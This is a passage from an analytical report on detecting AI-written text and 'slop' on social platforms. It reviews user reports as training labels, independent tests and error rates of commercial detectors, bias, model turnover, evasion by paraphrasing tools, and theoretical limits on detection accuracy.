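A good detector may be better than the average reader at telling a platform whether AI wrote a post. User reports are more useful as evidence of which posts readers find worthless than of which posts AI wrote.

### Cues that help and cues that mislead

Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments were hardly more accurate than chance, but they agreed with each other slightly more than they would have by chance. They shared some wrong ideas about what AI writing looks like. Many took grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, although all three were more typical of the human texts. They also took first-person writing and family stories as signs of a human writer, although these were no more common in human texts than in AI-written ones.

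Some of their cues were sound, since repetitive self-descriptions were 47% more likely to be AI-written and nonsensical ones 23% more likely. The researchers asked a separate group only whether texts were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. A simple rule based on the answers about nonsense and repetition identified the source with 58.8% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for people who judged the source directly. A report button labelled "repetitive" might have given better evidence of AI authorship than one labelled "AI-written", at least for those older models.

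Frequent chatbot users look for more specific signs than other people do. In Russell and colleagues' study, non-experts were suspicious of any "fancy" word and of a neutral tone. The experts, who used chatbots often, looked for words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", as well as predictable sentence patterns and quotations that all sounded alike. These signs sometimes misled them. When they mistook a human-written article for AI writing, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used words like "delve".

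The cues readers rely on also go out of date. One of the five experts caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro. That expert treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

Readers recognise some models' writing more often than others'. Joos and colleagues' participants identified 49% of the posts that Claude had reworked and 37% of those that Gemma had. If people report posts in the same way, a classifier trained on their reports will see too many examples of Claude's style and too few of Gemma's. Readers also suspected more of the posts that the models had been asked to make "not sound like AI" (45%) than of those they had only been asked to refine (39%).

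### What wrong labels do to a classifier

Random errors in training labels, a form of label noise, mostly increase the number of examples a classifier needs. Suppose readers label every post and get 20% of the labels wrong, regardless of what the post says. Posts with an unmistakably artificial style then get the label "AI" 80% of the time, and unmistakably human ones 20% of the time. The artificial posts still get the label more often, but the difference has shrunk from 100 percentage points to 60. As a rough rule, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of that difference, so the classifier needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many as it would with correct labels. With 40% of labels wrong, it needs 25 times as many. A large network can also memorise individual wrong labels if its developers train it for too long.

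Reports are a lopsided kind of label, because readers ignore most posts of both kinds. Suppose a reader reports 5% of the AI-written posts they see and 1% of the human-written ones. If those rates are the same for every style of post, then

*r*(*x*) = 0.01 + 0.04 × *p*(*x*),

where *r*(*x*) is the chance that a reader reports a post with wording *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the probability that AI wrote it. The report rate rises with the probability of AI authorship, so a classifier that learns to predict reports will still rank posts in the right order. Only the threshold has to change. A post is more likely AI-written than not if its predicted report rate is above 3%, not above 50%.

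Systematic errors remain however many reports are collected. Suppose readers report 4% of formal posts and 1% of informal ones, whoever wrote them. A classifier trained on these reports will learn to recognise formal prose, and another million reports would only make it better at doing so. Human authors who write formally would lose reach. The developers might not notice, because the classifier would also do well on a test set of reports with the same error.

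### Counting reports

Waiting for several reports before acting on a post seems an obvious way to reduce errors. Keep the rates of 5% and 1%, and suppose that 10% of posts are AI-written. The odds that a post is AI-written start at 1 to 9. Each report multiplies them by five, because a reader is five times as likely to report an AI-written post as a human one. After *k* reports the odds are

(1/9) × 5ᵏ.

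The probability that a post is AI-written is 36% with one report, 74% with two and 93% with three. This calculation ignores views without a report and assumes that readers' decisions are independent, given whether the post is AI-written.

Ignoring the viewers who didn't report a post can make a large difference. Each of them multiplies the odds that the post is AI-written by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so the effect is small for one viewer but grows with the number of viewers. Three reports from 20 viewers give an 87% probability that the post is AI-written, while three from 100 viewers give only 20%, because readers would normally report an AI-written post about five times in 100 views.

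Independence is harder to ensure. If two people report a post only because they have seen someone else call it slop, their reports add no information and the probability stays at 36%. People who coordinate their reports produce the same effect deliberately. Readers who have never communicated can also make the same mistake. Suppose a tenth of human-written posts are so formal that readers report them as often as AI-written posts, at 5%. Suppose also that readers report the other human-written posts rarely enough that the average for all human-written posts is still 1%. The probabilities then change as follows.

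| Reports | Same report rate for all human posts | Readers mistake formal posts for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 74% | 50% |
| 3 | 93% | 52% |

In the right-hand column, the probability never passes 53%, no matter how many reports a post receives. This is because almost every post with several reports is either AI-written or formal, and further reports don't help distinguish the two.

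Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found eight books that at least two reviewers had accused of being AI-written. For four of them, reviewers pointed to concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or AI-generated pictures. For others, reviewers complained only of poor writing and a machine-like style, or gave no evidence. One of these books, a guide to a computer security exam, drew four accusations. Exam guides are formulaic by design, so the four reviewers may have reacted to the same dull prose.

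The factor of five may also be too high. If reports were only as informative as the judgements in Joos and colleagues' experiment, each would multiply the odds by about 1.9, and three independent reports would give a probability of 44%. People who choose to report a post may be better judges than people who are required to answer, or they may report because they are more annoyed.

### Posts without reports

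Readers cannot report posts that the platform hides, which is one reason to let a small random share of flagged posts circulate. If the platform releases 1% of them, it can count each resulting label 100 times to represent the posts it held back, but a label from a careless click is then also counted 100 times.

A post that readers saw but did not report may still be AI-written. Suppose 10,000 posts get 20 views each, and AI wrote 1,000 of them. If readers report AI-written posts on 5% of views and human-written posts on 1%, about 358 of the AI-written posts will get no report. About 642 AI-written posts and 1,640 human-written posts will get at least one. If the platform labelled every reported post "AI" and every other post "human", 72% of its "AI" labels would be wrong.

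Users often leave a post unreported because they never considered whether AI wrote it. Ramos describes a small study in which participants who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, while those who did not know were right 52% of the time. A social feed rarely prompts users to think about authorship. Joos and colleagues' participants had to consider it, and they still tended to assume that a person had written the post.

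Developers can use positive-unlabelled learning, which treats unreported posts as a mixture of AI-written and human-written text and relies on an estimate of how many are AI-written. The standard version assumes that every reported post is AI-written, so a platform would have to check the reports first.

### What readers mean by slop

Whether a post is slop depends partly on the reader. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, hired professional copy-editors and gave them a guide to the signs of slop. Three of them labelled the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers to search queries. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

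κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is how often two people agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the simple question of whether a text was slop, the three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Kappa can look low when one label is much rarer than the other, but a measure that allows for this gave only 0.07 to 0.21.

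The editors agreed more about which passages had problems. In the news articles, 64% to 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. LinkedIn's editors work from detailed definitions, so they may agree more often than these three did. Members who click a button to report a post have no shared definition and don't highlight passages.

The standard for calling text slop varies with the kind of text. Shaib and colleagues found that editors tended to call a news article slop if it was wordy, irrelevant or wrong in tone, while factual errors and poor structure mattered more in short answers. Reports on comments may therefore mean something different from reports on posts, even if users file both with the same button.

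Some people use "AI-generated" to mean "generic". Dibia found reviewers in 2024 and 2025 who called books AI-generated even though they were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Seven of the 36 accusations that could be classified by their evidence gave none. Reviewers who suspected AI also complained much more about shallow content than other dissatisfied readers did.

If this use of "slop" spreads, users may report different things as slop in 2025 and 2027, and a classifier trained on both years' reports will learn a mixture. A platform can give recent reports more weight, but it then has less data. It can also ask editors to relabel the same set of old posts every few months. Because the posts stay the same, a rise from 30% labeled slop one year to 45% the next would show that the editors' standard had changed.

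### Ways to correct for unreliable labels

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each judge is when nobody knows the right answers. Applied to user reports, the method starts with a provisional verdict on each post, such as the majority view of the readers who judged it. It treats those verdicts as true and calculates how often each reader reports AI-written and human-written posts. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to the readers who appear more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results hardly change.

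A report from reader *j* multiplies the odds that a post is AI-written by *a*ⱼ/*b*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ is the share of AI-written posts that the reader reports and *b*ⱼ is the share of human-written posts that they report. If someone reports 20% of AI-written posts and 1% of human-written ones, each of their reports multiplies the odds by 20. If someone reports 3% of both, their reports leave the odds unchanged.

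This works best when the same people judge many of the same posts. Someone who has reported only two posts provides very little data for estimating their reliability. The basic method also assumes that readers make mistakes independently. If most of them mistake formal prose for AI, it will treat their shared mistake as the truth and give less weight to the few who disagree. Reliability can also change. The expert who was fooled by o1-pro would have received a high weight for judging GPT-4o's articles, and would have kept it while missing five out of six of o1-pro's. Starting with some posts that have trustworthy labels, and estimating reliability again when new models come out, would reduce these problems.

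Another remedy is to build the error rates into training. In the running example, the developers would compare the reports with 0.01 + 0.04 × *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the classifier's estimate that AI wrote the post, rather than with *f*(*x*) itself. The classifier can then give a high score to a post that only 5% of viewers report. But the correction depends on accurate error rates. If readers report 5% of formal human posts and the developers assume 1%, the classifier will rate formal posts as almost certainly AI-written.

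Expert audits can supply those rates. Editors or experienced chatbot users would label a random sample of posts, including some that nobody had reported, and the platform would compare their labels with members' reports for each style of writing. Russell and colleagues paid each annotator $2 per article, so five labels on each of 10,000 articles would cost $100,000. Short posts should be cheaper, but experts may be less accurate on them. Auditors also get tired. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy fell after about 30 items, and participants increasingly called everything fake.

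Old posts are easier to label. In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (2026), Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues assumed that people had written almost everything posted before 2019, because capable text generators were not yet publicly available. Like Pangram, they repeatedly retrained detectors on human texts that had been wrongly flagged, each time adding the highest-scoring half.

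The gains were modest. For one version of Raidar, the detector based on rewriting, the false positive rate on 2019 YouTube comments fell from 13.9% to 11.0% for CNN videos, from 16.9% to 15.3% for MSNBC videos and from 14.8% to 9.3% for Fox News videos. The researchers had continued training until the rate reached 1%, which means that much of the improvement did not carry over to these comments.

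A platform could also use old posts to test the users who report posts, for example in an optional quiz, because anyone who says AI wrote a post from 2015 is almost certainly wrong. This would reveal false alarms but not how much AI-written text a user misses. It also would not help to measure judgements of slop, since people were writing empty posts long before 2019.

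## How accurate are detectors on real posts?

The best commercial detectors rarely flag human writing as AI-written. The share of AI-written text they miss varies far more, from almost none to four-fifths, and depends heavily on which model wrote it. Most of the evidence comes from essays, reviews, scientific abstracts and web pages. Researchers have tested commercial detectors much less on short social media posts.

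### Independent tests

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports one of the broader tests. It used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and customer reviews, and had four AI models each write a counterpart to every passage. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI-written ones, depending on the model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed 0.3% to 2.9%. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.1% but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. An older open-source detector flagged 95% of the human passages at the same threshold.

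The researchers also picked the best threshold for each detector and genre. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. This tuning overstates a detector's accuracy because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same texts they then scored, whereas a platform has to choose a threshold before it knows which posts are AI-written.

In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three detectors on text from newer models and on 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 established writers. At their default settings, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. Originality.ai flagged 4%, nearly all of them fiction. When Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", no detector missed more than 1%. When the models had to imitate an author's style from five sample passages, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11%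 and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific prose was the hardest to catch, and each detector missed roughly a quarter of those imitations.

Researchers may test a detector on old human texts that its developers also used to train it. Pangram's starting collection included millions of reviews, and Jabarian and Imas tested it on reviews from public datasets. Any overlap would make Pangram's false positive rate look too low.

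Private texts avoid most of this problem. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had access to 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, about half of them from the three admissions cycles before applicants could make much use of ChatGPT. Pangram labelled at most 0.1% of the essays from those cycles as AI-written, and GPTZero labelled 0.1% to 0.3% as AI-written with high confidence. The low false positive rates therefore don't seem to depend on detectors having already seen the test texts.

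Three other tests from 2026 also found few or no false positives. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found none from Pangram or GPTZero on 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 older abstracts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), it flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before the spread of AI writing.

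| Test | Human texts | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI-written texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | Pangram, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| | | GPTZero, threshold 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | Pangram 3.3.2, default | 0% | 0% (plain request), 10% (imitation) |
| | | GPTZero, default | 0% | 1% (plain request), 11% (imitation) |
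| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | Pangram 3.2, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 2.6% (written from the article) |
| | | GPTZero, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 15.7% (written from the article) |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts | Pangram 3.3.2, default | 0.02% | 6.5–79.8% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | Pangram 4 | 0.01% | 29% (non-English texts) |

None of these samples consists of social media posts. Dutta and colleagues tested academic detectors, but no commercial ones, on real Reddit and YouTube comments from 2019. They set the detectors they could train to a false positive rate of 1% on the original test data. Two of these, Raidar and Ghostbuster, wrongly flagged 9% to 18% and 12% to 21% of the comments, respectively. RADAR, which came already trained, wrongly flagged 40% to 73%. Evidently, a detector's false positive rate can be much higher on comments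 than on the texts its developers chose. Nobody has published a comparable test that shows whether Pangram or GPTZero deteriorates that much.

### Length

Detectors have few words to work with in a short post. Jabarian and Imas separately tested detectors on passages of under 50 words, which they called stubs. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human stubs, depending on genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Pangram's errors probably came from very low thresholds, since it had made no such errors in the whole collection at a threshold of 0.5.

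Misses increased too. GPTZero missed 13% of the Amazon reviews and 20% of the restaurant reviews that Gemini 2.0 Flash had written, while Pangram missed 1% and 7%. The worst figures were for news. Pangram missed 22% of the stubs by Claude Opus 4, but that group seems to have had only nine passages, so 22% would be two misses. Originality.ai did not score some of the stubs because they were too short. Dutta and colleagues found detection so unreliable on short posts such as tweets that they excluded texts of 50 tokens or fewer from their final evaluation.

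A detector's rating of a passage can also change with the amount of text submitted. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that after a reader accused him of using AI, Pangram rated a section of about 300 words from one of his essays 100% AI-written, with high confidence. It rated the whole essay, about 5,000 words, 100% human. When deBoer split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those human as well. He says he wrote the essay without AI.

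One wrong result does not disprove a low error rate, especially when an accuser can choose which passage to test. A writer with 1,000 essays of that length has published about 17,000 sections of 300 words. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, anyone who checked them all should expect to find one or two false positives. The conflicting verdicts on the section and the whole essay are a bigger problem for Pangram, because it returned both with high confidence and at least one was wrong.

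### AI-assisted text

Much of the disagreement about accuracy concerns text that a person wrote and a model revised. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of published abstracts and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the revised abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively.

Karr and colleagues treat these flags as a danger to honest writers who use AI within the rules. Whether they are depends on how much of the text the model changed. The prompt required at least some rewriting and did not limit the model to fixing grammar, so some of the edited texts may have contained little of the writer's wording. A detector that flags such a text may have correctly identified the wording as AI-written, even though the ideas and research were the writer's own.

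Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered its flag rate for revised recent abstracts only from 85% to 80%, because most scores were near one end of the scale. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors including GPTZero and Pangram, and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

Detectors are much less reliable when they use a "mixed" or "AI-assisted" label. Pangram wrongly labelled at most 0.1% of the older essays in Isley and colleagues' collection as AI-written, but counting its "mixed" verdicts as well raised the false positive rate to between 1.4% and 2.8%. Each applicant had submitted five essays, which increased the chance of at least one error per applicant. In the 2021 cycle, before ChatGPT existed, 7.2% of applicants had at least one essay that Pangram labelled AI-written or mixed, compared with 0.4%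 who had one labelled AI-written. A platform that wants to avoid punishing honest authors should act only on the "AI-written" label.

### Non-native writers, other groups and other languages

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues published the best-known evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English writers. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written in preparation for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but correctly classified nearly all essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors of that time relied on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common, predictable words. When ChatGPT replaced some of those words with richer vocabulary, the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

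That result no longer holds for the leading commercial detectors, at least on long English essays. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken the TOEFL or a similar test, more often than others. GPTZero claims no false positives on 914 school essays by English-language learners. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports that another blogger ran Pangram on 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. It flagged none, although critics had suggested that it mistakes careful African English for AI writing. But if Pangram's false positive rate on such articles were 2%, a sample of 150 would still produce no flags about 5% of the time.

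There is some evidence on the other side. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares academic manuscripts by non-native writers before and after professional editing, so the author and topic stay the same and only the style changes. Nakajima and Mizuno cite research in which such editing changed the false positive rate. If so, a writer's chance of being wrongly flagged could depend on whether they can afford an editor.

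Academic detectors also differ in whose comments they wrongly flag. In Dutta and colleagues' sample of Reddit comments from 2019, Binoculars flagged 21% of those from a forum called BlackPeopleTwitter and about 15% of those from forums for Democrats and Republicans. Raidar flagged BlackPeopleTwitter least, at 9%, compared with 11% for Republicans and 18% for Democrats. Detectors were more consistent on comments about LGBTQ people. The researchers ran three detectors on both YouTube comments about LGBTQ people and YouTube comments in general, and all three flagged the comments about LGBTQ people more often. On CNN's videos, Ghostbuster flagged 28% of comments about LGBTQ people and 17% of comments in general. The researchers also concluded that detectors slightly disfavour liberal discussion, but this depends on the detector, since Ghostbuster flagged the Republican forum more often than the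 Democratic one.

In languages other than English, the main known problem is that detectors miss AI-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that, on one multilingual benchmark, Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English AI-written texts and an open detector caught 36%. A network with members around the world that relied on such a detector would enforce the same rule more strictly in some languages than in others.

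### New generators and paraphrase

A detector's accuracy can drop sharply when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno used 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points and wrote a new one from them, so only the wording was AI-generated. The researchers trained detectors on these texts and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

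A detector trained on the same model version it had to recognise typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. A detector trained only on the same vendor's earlier versions caught over 85% in 18 cases out of 20. In the other two cases, it caught 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the study. Training only on new models doesn't solve the problem, because people keep using old ones and old posts stay online. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

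The failures mostly followed changes in vocabulary. To compare two versions, the researchers counted how often each used every word, which gave two frequency distributions, *P* and *Q*. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q* ‖ *M*),

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 if both versions use every word equally often and 1 if they share no words. The higher it was, the worse a detector trained on one version did on the other (the rank correlation was −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the two versions whose vocabulary was furthest from that of any predecessor. A platform could make this comparison with a sample of a new model's output, before its detector starts to miss real posts.

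One way to cover every model is to run many detectors together. Nakajima and Mizuno flagged an abstract if any of 23 specialised detectors did. This caught nearly all the AI text but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, compared with 1% for each detector alone. If the detectors' errors had been fully independent, the combined rate would have been 21% (1 − 0.99²³). A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

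Pangram's results varied just as much. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, even though the researchers counted a miss only when Pangram classified a text as fully human. Newer models were not harder for it to detect in general. Scientific abstracts being hard to classify can't explain the worst results either, because Pangram missed only 2.6% of the abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash wrote from scratch for Karr and colleagues. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, and its successor may recognise Muse-Glimmer better. But a platform can't use a test on last year's models to determine how well a detector works now.

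Paraphrasing can have a similar effect. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas reworded their AI-written texts with StealthGPT, a humanizer. GPTZero missed about half or more of the reworded texts in most genres, while Pangram caught nearly all of the longer ones. A year later Karr and colleagues reworded AI-written texts with a different tool, Undetectable AI, and both detectors missed more than 96% of them. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the reworded texts kept their meaning.

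### What the companies claim

LinkedIn's 94% figure is hard to compare with any of these results. The Next Web reported that in early tests the system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time. Taken literally, this is the true positive rate for posts that LinkedIn's editors would call generic, whether a person or an AI wrote them. If LinkedIn meant accuracy over all posts, the figure could be nearly meaningless, because a classifier that never flags anything is right 94% of the time in a sample where 6% of posts are generic. LinkedIn has not published the sample, the threshold or a false positive rate.

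Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy, with one false positive in 10,000, according to Watkins in *How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less*. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a lower false positive rate for academic essays, one in 25,000, and contrasts it with the one in 200 that its competitor Turnitin reports. The companies measured these rates on different essays, so the comparison is only rough.

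Most independent tests are too small to check Pangram's claimed false positive rate of one in 10,000. If a detector makes no errors on *n* human texts, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For the 200 human texts on which Pangram and GPTZero made no errors in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), that limit is 1.5%. For Jabarian and Imas's 1,992 passages it is 0.15%, which is fifteen times the rate Pangram claims. To confirm that rate, a detector would have to make no errors on about 30,000 human texts.

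The 20,100 web pages come closest. Two wrong flags among them is a rate of almost exactly one in 10,000, but with so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 83,000 to one in 2,800. Pangram's claim is therefore credible for ordinary web pages, but the support for it on 40-word social posts is much weaker.

Pangram's lead over its competitors is also fairly well established. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors at a threshold of 0.5 and gave Pangram an average score of 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897. Researchers are not always fully independent of the companies they test. Isley and colleagues thank GPTZero for free access, and Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for the use of its service. Neither paper is promotional, though, and Karr and colleagues sharply criticize both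 products.

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. According to the commission, the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose content in independent testing, because the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing. Tossing a coin would be right about 50% of the time. The final order, which followed in August, bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without reliable evidence and requires it to notify eligible customers.

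Workado's mistake is easy to repeat. A company can honestly measure high accuracy on one kind of text and then advertise it for all kinds. Applying the results for scientific abstracts to LinkedIn comments would be much the same mistake.

### From error rates to wrong flags

Small differences in the false positive rate matter a lot on a large platform. If 10% of a million posts are AI-written, a detector that catches 94% of them correctly flags 94,000 posts. The 94% is LinkedIn's number, used here only as an illustration, since LinkedIn measured something else. The number of wrong flags depends on what share of the other 900,000 posts the detector flags.

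| False positive rate | Human posts wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 68% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 99.9% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, almost a third of the flagged posts are human-written. For 99% of flagged posts to be AI-written, the false positive rate would need to be about 0.1%. The leading commercial detectors appear to achieve that on long English texts, but the academic detectors that Dutta and colleagues tested have rates nearly 100 times that level or more.

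A detector's precision rises with the share of posts that are AI-written, but the risk of a wrong flag for each human-written post stays the same. If 42% of posts are AI-written, a detector with a 5% false positive rate still has a precision of 93%, but each human-written post has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged.

An author's chance of being wrongly flagged at least once grows with each post. Someone who posts three times a week writes 156 posts a year. The chance of at least one wrong flag in that year is 79% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 1.5% at a rate of 0.01%. These figures assume that every post carries the same independent risk. In practice, a person with an unusually formal style might be wrongly flagged repeatedly while most others never are.

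In October 2026, a dispute over an award-winning novel by David Silva Rojas raised questions about how reliable detectors are (Pérez Colomé and Llaneras, 2026, *Can one AI tell if another has written a novel?*). The same month, *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) discussed what a claim of accuracy means for a single text, after a critic accused the author of a prize-winning story of using a language model. An error rate is an average over many texts, and the disputed text may be unlike most of them. Drafts, notes and the author's other work can provide evidence about that text.

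### How much of a feed is AI-written?

Detector companies also use their products to estimate how common AI writing is. Pangram estimated that 41% of long LinkedIn posts are AI-written. In July, Moore (2026) reported in *'AI writing is now a problem everywhere on social media'* that the share was nearly half.

GPTZero published a larger analysis on 3 December 2026. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that the company's browser extension had scanned 43 million distinct posts since February on nine social, writing and review sites. From July to October, it flagged 42% of posts scanned on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% each on Reddit and YouTube. Across all five networks, it flagged 18% and labelled another 3% mixed.

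A flagged share is not the same as the AI-written share. If *f* is the share of posts that a detector flags, *t* its true positive rate and *p* its false positive rate, then the AI-written share *b* is

*b* = (*f* − *p*) / (*t* − *p*).

The correction can be large or small. The error rates in the table below are invented, since nobody has published GPTZero's for these posts.

| Detector's error rates | LinkedIn (42% flagged) | Reddit (5% flagged) |
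|---|---|---|
| Catches 98%, wrongly flags 1% | 42% | 4% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 69% | 7% |
| Catches 98%, wrongly flags 5% | 40% | 0% |

False positives hardly affect the estimate for LinkedIn, which is too low if the detector misses many AI-written posts. On Reddit, a false positive rate of 5% would account for every flagged post. The conclusion that LinkedIn has far more AI-written posts than Reddit is therefore much more reliable than any exact figure for Reddit.

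*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* measures false positives by running its detector on pages from before AI writing was common. An open model flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 old pages, or 7.9%. Pangram 4 found no AI writing in any of those pages, so the flags were almost certainly errors. LinkedIn could run the same test on its members' posts from 2015 to correct for false positives, but the test wouldn't show how many AI-written posts the detector misses.

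Estimates also depend on which detector is used and which verdicts are counted. On the same set of admissions essays submitted in 2025, Pangram labelled 23% as AI-written, while GPTZero labelled 29% with high confidence, and 54% when Isley and colleagues included "mixed" verdicts at any level of confidence. The similarity between Pangram's 41% and GPTZero's 42% on LinkedIn is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, particularly because Pangram counted only long posts.

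Detectors flag longer posts more often, which affects the comparison. GPTZero flagged 38% of posts between 1,000 and 2,000 characters, about twice its overall share. People may use AI more for long posts, but detectors are also better at recognising AI in them, and the two effects are hard to separate. Pangram's figure can't be applied to LinkedIn's many short posts. GPTZero's sample may be unrepresentative because it consists of posts that users of an AI-detecting browser extension saw in their feeds. These users may follow unusual people or work in industries where AI writing is especially common.

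LinkedIn objects that such figures measure AI writing rather than slop. A thoughtful post that a model phrased counts towards the 42% just as an empty one does. LinkedIn has an obvious interest in making this argument. Pangram and GPTZero have an interest too, because they sell detectors and a feed full of AI writing helps their sales.

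## Is there a limit that no detector can pass?

A detector that reads only the finished text will make some mistakes whenever people and language models can produce the same wording. For example, either might write "Congratulations on the new role!" under a colleague's post, and a detector can't tell from those words alone which one did. The unavoidable error rate depends on how much human and AI writing overlap and how much text the detector can read.

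### How overlap limits accuracy

The best-known argument for a limit comes from Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They treat AI writing and human writing as two probability distributions, *M* and *H*, over all possible texts. The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two are:

TV = ½ × Σ |*M*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)|,

where the sum runs over every possible text *x*. TV is 0 if both distributions give every text the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

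Suppose that there are only four kinds of post:

| Kind of post | Share of AI posts | Share of human posts |
|---|---|---|
| Polished list | 40% | 10% |
| Polished story | 30% | 20% |
| Rough list | 20% | 30% |
| Rough story | 10% | 40% |

The differences are 30, 10, 10 and 30 percentage points. Half their sum is 40 points, so TV is 0.4. A detector that flags all polished posts catches 70% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 30% of the human ones, which is also a gap of 40 points, and no other rule gives a wider gap. For example, flagging rough lists as well would add more false positives than true positives, and not flagging polished stories would lose more true positives than false positives.

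The same reasoning works for real texts. The true positive rate is the probability that *M* gives to the flagged texts, the false positive rate is the probability that *H* gives to them, and TV is the largest gap that any set of texts can produce. Therefore

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve (AUROC), which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The curve can't rise above the false positive rate plus TV, or above 1. Adding up the space under that ceiling gives (1 − TV)²/2 + TV × (1 − TV) + TV, which simplifies to Sadasivan and colleagues' bound:

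AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

A better algorithm can bring a detector closer to these limits but not past them. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) expresses the same limit in terms of average error. If human and AI texts are equally common, even an ideal detector misclassifies (1 − TV)/2 of them on average, so detection can be perfect only if no text could come from both sources.

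Sadasivan and colleagues also predict that more advanced models will imitate human writing more closely, which would reduce TV and make reliable detection harder. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and calls detection a "transient phenomenon" that will work only until models come close enough to human writing.

### What more text can do

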